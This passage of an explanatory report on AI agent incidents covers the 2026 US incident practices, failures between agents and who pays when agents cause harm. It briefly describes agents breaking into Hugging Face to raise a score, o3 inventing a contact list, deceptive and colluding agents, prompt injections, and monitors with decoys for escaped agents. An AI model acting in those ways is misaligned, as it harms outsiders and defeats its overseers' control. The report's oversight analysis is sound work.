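In the anaesthetic case, T₁ gives the clinic the reserved stock, T₂ takes its payment and T₃ sends out the van. To compensate, the supplier would recall the van, refund the money and restore the dental practice's reservation. Each of these steps can fail or hurt someone. If the clinic has booked patients because it expects the delivery, taking the stock back shifts the harm from the dental practice's patients to the clinic's. A person who can see both customers' situations should therefore make that decision.

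Some effects have no compensating step. The supplier can't recall anaesthetic that the clinic has injected, and the patients who went home have lost their morning. A stranger who has read a secret can't be made to forget it, although if the secret is a password, changing it makes the stranger's copy useless.

The agent's memory needs repair too. After the order went through, the agent may have saved a note that marking orders "urgent" cuts delivery from eight days to one. If the clinic changes its rules but leaves the note, the agent has a reason to look for another way to get priority. Restoring the memory to its state before the order removes the note but also the record of the order, so the agent may order again. The clinic should keep a copy of the faulty memory as evidence, restore the earlier version, and then use the audit trail to add back the facts about open orders. It also has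 to find anything the agent passed to other agents or left on shared systems, as AISI's test agent did with its public instructions.

Recovery is harder when an incident occurs during training. If developers penalise transcripts in which the model mentions breaking a rule, the model may learn to stop mentioning it. New US guidance calls for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time.

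### The ten US practices of October 2026

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published that guidance on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten practices for incidents that arise while organisations train or test agents. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, which federal agencies were told to use in an executive order, as ExecutiveGov explains.

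An analysis in the National Law Review defines an SI control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or keep it under human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

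"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The Hugging Face intrusion qualifies, but a payment caused by prompt injection does not, because an attacker instructed it. The anaesthetic order probably doesn't qualify either, since the clinic had no rule about urgency. Someone could argue, though, that taking another customer's stock broke an implicit rule.

| Stage | Practice | What operators should do |
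|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit access and network connections, and expect agents to find mistakes in the set-up |
| | 2. Readiness | Hold drills, open a channel for outside reports, use independent auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, harness, host machine and network; plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent |
| | 4. Securing the monitors | Test them with simulated attacks and keep agents away from the logs |
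| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve model weights, environments, time-stamped logs and refused tool calls |
| | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke credentials, remove hidden ways back in |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuild from trusted copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts with their responders |
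| | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share details of incidents and near-misses voluntarily |
| | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Investigators should have people verify key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family than the one involved in the incident. They can replay the incident to test the new controls. The Vanguard USA adds that runs should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

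All ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies state that they are not legal guidance. Laws that already require a report, for example to CISA, still apply. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a standard for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms. It also advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve legal protections. That advice could conflict with the eighth practice, because a company that keeps its findings confidential in case of a lawsuit has less reason to give transcripts to the people its agent harmed.

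NIST's wider plans are in Internal Report 8621, which summarises a workshop on 14 May with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to revise its main guide to incident response, SP 800-61. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would matter more to the dental practice, which lost its stock without anyone breaching a system. NIST may also update its guide to managing logs, but it has set no deadlines for any of these changes.

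Participants pointed out that vendors, cloud companies and resellers may hold the records an investigator needs. According to ExecutiveGov, participants asked for contract terms covering notice of incidents, audit rights, commitments to preserve evidence, and clear communication channels.

### Whether the guidance leaves out the victims

The TechRadar article argues that the practices serve laboratories and leave victims exposed. Its author estimates that about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and that none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. The author's company, Mitiga, sells incident response and so gains if companies feel exposed, but readers can compare the argument with the guidance itself.

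The article is right about who the guidance is for. CISA addresses it to organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, and adds only that the practices may also apply to deployers. The article is also right that the definition excludes prompt injection, and that the monitoring practice lists the model, harness, host and network but not accounts and access tokens, which are often all that a victim can see. The instruction to revoke credentials covers only those under the laboratories' own control, so an outsider has to find and cancel the rest.

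The claim that victims are not covered goes too far. Under the eighth practice, operators should notify third parties, even those that were not the agent's final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. The article itself acknowledges this notification requirement. The second practice calls for a channel through which outsiders can report trouble. If OpenAI and Anthropic had followed these practices promptly, their victims would have been better informed.

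A larger gap lies in who counts as affected. The practice on notice refers to parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited. That leaves out Scott Shambaugh, whose systems were untouched when an agent published its attack on him, and the dental practice, whose systems were also untouched. The recovery stage concerns the operator's own agents and controls and does not cover restoring what an outsider lost. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, similarly defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a government body.

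### What an affected outsider needs

The dental practice first needs a notice, and the supplier has to send it, because the clinic doesn't know that the practice exists. Besides saying that the delivery is late, a useful notice would state that an automated system moved the stock, when it did so, under which transaction number, and which records the practice should keep. It has to arrive before anyone's logs expire.

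The notice should also name a contact who can pause the agent before its next action and preserve the evidence. SANS asks companies whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. A large company can prepare for that, but a dental practice or a volunteer programmer can't be expected to plan for agents they have never heard of. Deployers should therefore publish a contact that anyone can reach without an account or contract.

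Evidence is harder to share, because the supplier's log also contains other customers' business. If each link in the log's hash chain uses a hash of the entry instead of the entry itself, the supplier can show the practice one entry and only the hashes of those that follow. The practice can then check the entry against a hash that the supplier deposited with someone else that morning. It still can't tell whether the supplier withheld another entry that matters, so in a serious dispute an independent person would have to read the whole log. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member federal board with no regulatory powers to investigate major incidents. The board would be unlikely to investigate a case about a box of anaesthetic.

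The remedy depends on when the problem is discovered. At seven in the morning, someone can still find anaesthetic elsewhere and drive it to the practice, but only if the supplier's staff learn overnight that their agent has moved the practice's stock. By noon the patients have gone home, and people can only rebook them, correct any record that blames the practice for the cancellations, and decide who pays for the lost day.

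## Failures that arise between agents and rules for shared environments

The same failure could happen again next week even if the dental practice is paid for its lost day. The clinic and the supplier could each inspect their own agent and find nothing to repair, because the harm came from how the two agents' rules interacted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals into three types: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as in a market.

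They also list seven conditions that can lead to these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, weak commitment and trust, security weaknesses, and emergent agency, in which a group of agents acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has. Network effects include errors that spread between agents and flaws that many agents share, and destabilising dynamics include feedback loops.

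The anaesthetic order doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The misreading of "urgent" looks like miscoordination, because both agents were working to complete the same sale. The two customers' competing claims to the stock look like conflict, but the practice had no agent in the exchange. Any scheme based on agents' goals has difficulty classifying failures that affect people whom no agent represents.

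### Misread orders, empty lakes and high prices

A standard order form prevents some misunderstandings, because software can reject a form with an empty field, but the two sides can still interpret a complete form differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Reid and colleagues also cite Cemri and colleagues, who traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between the agents.

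Agents can come into conflict without being hostile to one another. In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, language models share a renewable resource. In the fishing version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. The fish left each month double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake always refills. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to 50, and the next month's catch empties the lake. An agent that takes 15 gains 5 tonnes immediately, while all five share the later loss. Under neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, and even the best model of 2024 preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Three hundred purchasing agents that each order a little extra anaesthetic during a shortage would face much the same problem.

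Collusion can arise without any message between agents. Suppose two suppliers' agents adjust their prices every day to earn the highest profit. If each matches the other's price changes, both earn less after a cut and more after a rise. From these results alone, each agent can learn to stop undercutting. Assad and colleagues found signs of this among German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software, though the software did not use language models. Reid and colleagues report that margins rose by roughly 36% where two or three stations competed. The dates of adoption weren't public, so Assad and colleagues had to infer them from changes in how stations set prices. Fish and colleagues have since seen language models settle on similarly high prices in simulation. The evidence for collusion is stronger than for most failures between agents because it includes real markets.

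### Errors that spread and reactions that feed on themselves

Suppose an order passes through ten agents, each of which introduces an error 5% of the time, and no agent corrects an earlier mistake. The chance that the order arrives intact is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Later agents could correct some of the errors, but Barrak found that they corrected only a small fraction in systems with a planner, an executor and a critic.

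An error can also become accepted as fact. In the AI Village, a public experiment, models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, could have exposed the mistake early. Malicious instructions can spread the same way if they tell each agent to pass them on. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours.

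A feedback loop can start from a sensible reaction. Suppose the agents of 300 clinics all buy gloves from the cheaper of two suppliers. Each supplier's agent raises its price by 5% after a day of heavy orders and cuts it by 5% after a day with none.

| Day | Supplier A's price | Supplier B's price | Where all 300 buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 102.00 | A |
| 2 | 105.00 | 96.90 | B |
| 3 | 99.75 | 101.75 | A |
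| 4 | 104.74 | 96.66 | B |

Each supplier alternates between a rush of orders it may be unable to fill and a day with none. If the clinics' agents checked prices on different days, fewer would switch suppliers at once, and each supplier would react to a smaller surge.

### Ten agents with one flaw

Suppose ten agents each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. If one flaw in a shared model causes all their failures, all ten fail together 1% of the time. As with the filter that 300 clinics shared, the average failure rate is the same in both cases, so testing the agents one at a time can't distinguish the two cases.

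A small amount of sharing is enough to make joint failure likely. Let s be the chance that the shared flaw strikes, and r the chance that an agent otherwise fails for reasons of its own. The chance that all n agents fail is:

s + (1 − s) × r^n

If only a tenth of each agent's failures come from the shared flaw, s is 0.001. The probability that all ten agents fail together is then about 0.001, which is 10^17 times what it would be if they failed independently.

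Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. A clinic that has three models vote on whether an invoice is genuine therefore gets less protection than it would from three independent opinions. Agents also tend to defer to an apparent majority, so Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other agents' answers until each has given its own.

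### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is the most detailed experiment with agents on both sides of a market. Each simulated customer had an assistant agent, and each business had a service agent. The assistants did not know which businesses could meet a request or at what price, and the service agents did not know the customers' budgets. Agents could search, send messages, propose orders, pay or check for new messages. The customers and the businesses, which included Mexican restaurants, were all fictional.

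With ideal search, the leading models came close to the best result the market allowed, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model was severely biased towards the first proposal it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. In such a market, a supplier would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its goods. The clinic could reduce this bias by having its harness collect offers until a fixed time and then show them to the model together, in random order.

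Using fictional data lets the researchers know the best possible result and measure how far the agents fall short of it, but it makes the experiment less realistic. The five available actions include no refunds or reviews, so a seller that wins through speed and delivers poor goods doesn't face the consequences it would in a real market. Real suppliers would also all answer quickly once they knew that speed won orders, which would change the size of the advantage. Reid and colleagues add that even a good simulation goes out of date, because agents change the market they enter. The bias is worth testing for in a purchasing agent, but the 10- to 30-fold figure is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real market.

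### Who can act under one owner and under shared rules

Under each governance tier, different parties can deal with these failures.

| Failure | One owner | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read a term differently | The owner sets one meaning | Members agree on the meaning, and the platform enforces the form | Nobody can impose a meaning |
| A false or malicious message spreads | The owner pauses all its agents | The platform blocks the message, and members repair their own agents | Deployers protect their own agents, but nobody can stop the spread |
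| Sellers' agents keep prices high | Rarely arises | The platform watches prices and suspends agents | No operator sees the whole market |
| Many agents react at once | The owner limits their pace | The platform slows or halts trading | Nobody can halt every platform |
| One flaw affects many agents | The owner mixes models | Members can require one another to disclose their models | Nobody knows which agents share a model |

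A single owner can also limit how far its agents delegate. If each agent may launch five others, a chain three levels deep contains 155 sub-agents, and one five levels deep contains 3,905. A limit on depth is therefore useful, as is a cap on the total in case one agent launches far more than five. Reid and colleagues recommend giving sub-agents a maximum lifespan and ensuring that shutting down an agent also shuts down every sub-agent below it. An owner may still fail to use these controls in time, even when it runs every agent involved, as OpenAI did with the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face intrusion.

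A marketplace can set shared rules for admitting agents. It might require each member to name the principal behind its agent, accept limits on scarce stock and take part in joint tests. It can also require receipts and a cancellation period before a purchase becomes final. The rules have to bind everyone, because a clinic that voluntarily orders less during a shortage leaves more for clinics that don't, and a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to look for collusion by its own agent.

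Some disputes will remain, and often each side will claim that its agent acted correctly. The agreement therefore needs to name an arbitrator and specify in advance what counts as evidence.

### Whether rival companies can test their agents together

Joint tests are the hardest of these measures to arrange. SIPRI proposes neutral test environments where models from different providers can interact. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the International Telecommunication Union and an international network of government AI safety institutes could coordinate them.

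Companies could test their agents together without revealing commercial secrets. In ordinary business, a supplier's agent exchanges messages with a clinic's agent without revealing how it works, and agents in a test could do the same. The AI Village already brings together public models from rival companies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for unsafe behaviour, though they did not test how the models interacted. Reid and colleagues also cite a trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data.

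The objection to joint tests is that they could expose a deployed agent's settings, which contain more valuable secrets than the model does. A supplier's settings may include the lowest price it will accept and which customers come first in a shortage. A competitor might discover both by running thousands of practice negotiations. The supplier could enter false limits for the test, but the results might then reveal little about its real agent. A neutral operator could keep the real settings confidential and report only the failures, although even a list of failures would show rivals where the agent is weak. Agents for sellers that compete on price might also learn to collude during a joint test.

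The number of tests is also a problem. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 agents make 190 pairs, and changing one agent means retesting 19 pairs. Each test also needs many repetitions. Even then, testing pairs would miss the effect of 300 agents all placing urgent orders in the same week.

Joint testing looks feasible for narrow questions, such as whether two agents treat "urgent" the same way. A marketplace could require such a test for entry without learning anyone's prices. Testing how agents bargain would expose much more about the companies involved. A company that can't arrange a joint test can build stand-ins for its counterparties, for example from copies of its own agent. But two copies of the clinic's agent would probably agree on what "urgent" means, so the test would miss the misunderstanding that caused the trouble.

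### The 2010 crash and the trading halts that followed

Stock exchanges limit the damage when trading programs react badly to one another, rather than testing every program against every other. They learned much about how to do this from the crash of 6 May 2010. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

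At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then began reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

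At 2:45 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The price stopped falling and soon began to recover. Many individual shares continued to fall, and a few sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those shortly before the crash. SIPRI writes that the crash cost about a trillion dollars. Reid and colleagues give the same figure but describe the loss as temporary, which is more accurate, because most prices had recovered by about three o'clock. The causes are still disputed. A London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel.

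The regulators and exchanges then added protections that don't depend on how the trading programs behave. Since 2013, exchanges have rejected trades in a share at prices too far from its average over the previous five minutes. For large companies the limit is usually 5%. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The exchanges also revised their halts for the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the main index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. These halts stopped trading four times in March 2020.

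Halts can themselves cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard to value funds that held the paused shares. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it starts. Reid and colleagues would therefore keep the thresholds for agents secret when the halt protects a shared resource. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, which lets participants plan and check that the exchange treats everyone alike.

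A medical marketplace could copy the idea. If urgent orders for anaesthetic rose to three times their usual number in an hour, the platform could hold new orders while a person divided the stock. Emergency orders confirmed by telephone would still go through.

### Where nobody can call a halt

The five-second pause worked because one exchange controlled the market for those contracts, and regulators could impose the later rules on every stock exchange. No one has that authority in an open environment. If a malicious update to a popular tool spread through several public registries, each registry could withdraw its own copy, but none could make the others do the same or stop the agents that had already installed it.

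Agents are also bad at judging strangers. In WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, the agents assigned to deceive won 70% of games, although skilled human players find the game roughly balanced. When Kraidia and colleagues put one persuasive, hostile agent into group debates, the group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points. Reputation scores could help, but one agent can register a hundred identities that praise one another, so a score is only as reliable as the identity checks behind it. Websites can get certificates from Let's Encrypt, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents.

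Deployers can limit their own agents' exposure, but the missing infrastructure requires collective action. A company that paid for identity checks and monitoring by itself would also protect its competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to build the identity system, but none has taken it on. Before a halt could span several platforms, operators would have to agree on who may trigger it and how to reverse it. They would also need legal protection, because stopping a shared service would interrupt many honest users, and it is unclear whether the law would excuse whoever stopped it.

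## Who answers for harm, and what outsiders can check

Courts have had little chance to assess the legal risk of halting a shared service, but they have far more experience deciding who bears the loss when a payment goes to the wrong person. Suppose the clinic's manager tells the purchasing agent to pay the invoice on the supplier's website, and the agent sends 4,000 euros to a thief because of the false account there. The supplier still wants its money. The thief ought to repay the clinic, but nobody can find them, so the loss will fall on somebody who meant no harm.

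### Five parties that could have prevented one payment

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the agent handles account numbers it reads on a page | That pages can contain false details, but nothing about this invoice | Make the agent ask before paying a new account |
| Clinic, as deployer | The agent's access and approval rules | The supplier's real account number, from old invoices | Allow payments only to listed accounts |
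| Manager, as user | The wording of the request | Who the usual supplier was | Ask for a draft payment and check the number |
| Provider of the payment tool | How instructions reach the bank and warnings come back | Whether this customer had paid the account before, if it keeps a history | Hold the first payment to any new account |
| Supplier | The security of its website | Nothing, unless it checked the page | Keep the thief out, or warn customers quickly |

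In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) proposes dividing liability by how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. The clinic could have prevented this payment most easily, by checking the account number against the correct one it already had. The developer knew less about the supplier, but it could have built the same check into the agent for all 300 clinics that use it, and it probably has more money. The two criteria therefore point to different parties. Neither counts heavily against the manager, who wrote one sentence and may not have realised that the agent would take the account number from the page.

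Some American judges test for carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, times its size, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a clinic has a 2% chance each year of losing 4,000 euros to a false invoice, an expected loss of 80 euros. If a clerk can prevent nearly all of that loss by maintaining a payee list for 50 euros a year, the clinic is careless not to have one. If the developer can add a check for 10,000 euros a year and save 300 clinics a total of 24,000 euros, the developer is careless not to add it. But if every clinic kept its own list, the developer's check would save almost nothing. Each party's responsibility therefore depends on what it can reasonably expect the others to do.

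A US appeals court faced almost the same dispute in 2018, without any AI. A hacker got into a car dealer's email and sent false bank details to another dealer, which wired the hacker about $736,000 meant to pay for 20 cars. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford*, the court sent the case back for a trial on whether either dealer had failed to take ordinary care, so that the trial court could assign the loss according to fault. A court could also ask whether the clinic or the supplier had failed to take ordinary care, regardless of whether a clerk or an AI agent made the payment.

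The clinic's bank may also have had a chance to stop it. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer if they don't match. A clerk who sees the warning can phone the supplier, but an agent may carry on unless the payment tool passes the warning to the harness and the harness is set up to stop the payment in response.

### OpenAI's 2023 principle

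With five parties involved, each can blame another. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have chosen not to let the agent make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent.

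Shavit and colleagues concluded that "at least one human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. A human entity can be a person, a company or another legal body, but not the AI system alone. They wanted somebody always to have a reason to prevent harm. They proposed agreeing on best practices for each role, then looking for the party that had departed from them. They made no strong recommendation about how the law should divide the cost.

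The principle may not cover indirect harm. The dental practice lost its anaesthetic because the supplier's agent moved stock, so the clinic could argue that its own agent did the practice no direct harm. The principle also stops requiring anyone to answer for the harm once an insurer has compensated the victim, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense would still require an explanation.

Since 2023, guidance has developed faster than liability law. Reid and colleagues' advice to name a party for each agent is a version of the same idea, and the Singapore principles, NIST's tenets and the ten US practices supply some of the best practices that OpenAI wanted. None of these is binding, though a court could consult them when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI,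 but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Why rules for human agents fit software poorly

Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as estate agents and company buyers. Kolt combines it with the economic theory of the principal-agent problem, which studies what can go wrong when one party delegates work to another. He doesn't claim that agency law applies directly to software. In the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, only people and organisations with legal capacity can be agents. But the law has had to deal with four problems that AI agents also create:

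- **Unequal information.** A human agent must tell the principal about important facts. A buyer who noticed that a supplier's account number had changed would be expected to mention it.
- **Unclear authority.** An agent must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes ask. "Pay the invoice" probably doesn't mean "pay whatever account is on the page".
- **Divided loyalty.** An agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own. Software may have no interests of its own, but its developer does, and could make the clinic's agent favour suppliers that pay for the privilege.
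- **Delegation.** An agent may normally appoint a sub-agent only if the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal.

Agency law is useful here because it fills gaps in instructions. No clinic can list every way a payment might go wrong. Employers of human buyers have never had to, because they can rely on general duties, backed by three kinds of control that work much less well on software.

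Employers use incentives such as commission and the threat of dismissal because human agents care about money, but a model has no salary to lose. A developer could train one to value its own funds, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. Kolt adds that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often do so through incompetence, which a bonus can't fix. This describes the false payment well but the Hugging Face intrusion less well, because those agents were skilled enough to break in and did so to get a better score.

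Monitoring takes a lot of resources when agents work faster than people can follow, and some decisions are hard to judge even afterwards. Kolt quotes three other legal scholars who call it circular to have people check systems that are meant to outperform them. Even when monitoring finds a problem, someone still has to act on it.

A human agent who causes harm can lose their job, be fined, go to prison or lose their reputation. A clinic can switch off its AI agent, much as it would dismiss an employee, but the other penalties don't deter software. Training an agent to value its freedom would make prison a threat, but would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

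All three controls do work on the companies behind an agent, and Kolt would direct them there. Under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt warns against copying this rule carelessly, because it would reward a clinic for supervising its agent less. The rule that makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent suits the clinic better. It might well cover a clinic that gave an untested agent access to its bank account.

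Agency law normally limits a principal's liability to foreseeable harm, but AI agents do things that nobody foresaw. The law also expects more care from specialists. If courts held AI agents built for purchasing to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might stop making the specialized ones and leave that market to companies with less money to spend on safety.

Kolt also argues that loyalty to the user can't be the only goal, because an agent may serve its user at other people's expense, as happened with the urgent order. He leaves open how an agent should weigh a stranger's interests against its principal's, so his criteria help more with compensating the dental practice for its loss than with preventing it.

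### Legal personhood with compulsory insurance

Another proposal is to make the agent itself liable. The law would treat it as a legal person, as it does a company, so that an injured party could sue it. The agent would need money or insurance to pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. In 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

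If the agent itself were legally liable, a victim would have one defendant and would not need to work out which of five parties had failed. Companies can be held liable although they have no feelings, so software's lack of feelings is not a decisive objection. But companies have directors and employees who can respond to a penalty, and the agent may not have enough money to cover the harm.

Suppose an agent holds 10,000 euros and has a 1% chance each year of causing 60,000 euros of harm. The expected harm is 600 euros a year. If the law protects the owner's other assets, the owner can expect to lose only 100. A precaution that costs 300 euros and removes the risk is worth taking, but the owner saves money by skipping it. In general, if the agent holds K and the harm is L, the owner faces an expected cost of:

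P × min(L, K)

Compulsory insurance for the full 60,000 euros would correct this if the premium reflected the risk. The owner would pay about 600 euros a year without the precaution and almost nothing with it. But the benefit would then come entirely from the insurance, which the law can require the clinic to buy without making the agent a legal person, just as it requires car owners to buy insurance. Insurers would also need to estimate the risk, and nobody has reliable figures on how often agents in ordinary use harm outsiders.

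If agents were legal persons, a court would have to decide whether 300 copies of one agent are one person or 300, and a developer could move a risky agent into a legal shell with little money. Shavit and colleagues mention personhood with insurance as one of the more radical routes to accountability. This combination would help most where nobody can trace an agent's owner, but such an agent is also the least likely to be insured.

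### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system causes harm, the nearest employee often takes the blame because the software cannot. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that employee's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 essay of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

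One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish points to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

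A case from Arizona shows how hard the idea can be to apply. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was not simply a scapegoat, because she had failed at the one task she was there to do. But Uber had designed that task, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs help.

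The clinic's manager would be in a similar position if they had approved the false payment. Whether it is fair to blame them depends on what the approval screen showed and how long they had. If it showed the supplier's name and the amount, but not that the account was new, the manager could not have caught the problem by reviewing the request. If it showed a clear warning and the manager clicked through, they share the blame with whoever gave them 120 requests an hour. Employers are usually liable to outsiders for mistakes their staff make at work, so the clinic would probably have to pay in either case, though the manager could still lose their job.

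### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling involves a chatbot that only gave advice. After a death in the family in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. It told him that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. This was wrong, although the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

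In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, calling it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The case is well known but has limited legal force, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. It also only partly helps the clinic against the supplier, because Air Canada's own system produced the false statement, whereas a criminal put the false account number on the supplier's page.

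California has since ruled out a similar argument. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, so the five parties to the false payment could still blame one another.

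A company that supplies AI to others may be directly liable too. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, was turned down each time, and claimed that the screening discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' agent in the old legal sense, because they had handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether any discrimination took place. The reasoning could matter to a purchasing service that runs AI agents for clinics, since the clinics have handed it part of their buying.

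Courts have also dealt with contracts that programs made with each other. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, but Singapore's highest court held in 2020 that it had no right to. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program only followed his rules. That test is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer doesn't write a rule for each trade.

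Nearly every US state has a law that lets two programs form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The clinic therefore could not cancel the urgent anaesthetic order merely because everyone was asleep. In the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accessed the site. If an agent's access counts as the user's own, a court might more readily treat the agent's mistakes as the user's too.

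### The European rules and their dates

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes harm, whether or not it was careless. Component makers, which could include the provider of a payment tool, can also be liable. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. An outsider's attack doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product contributed to the harm.

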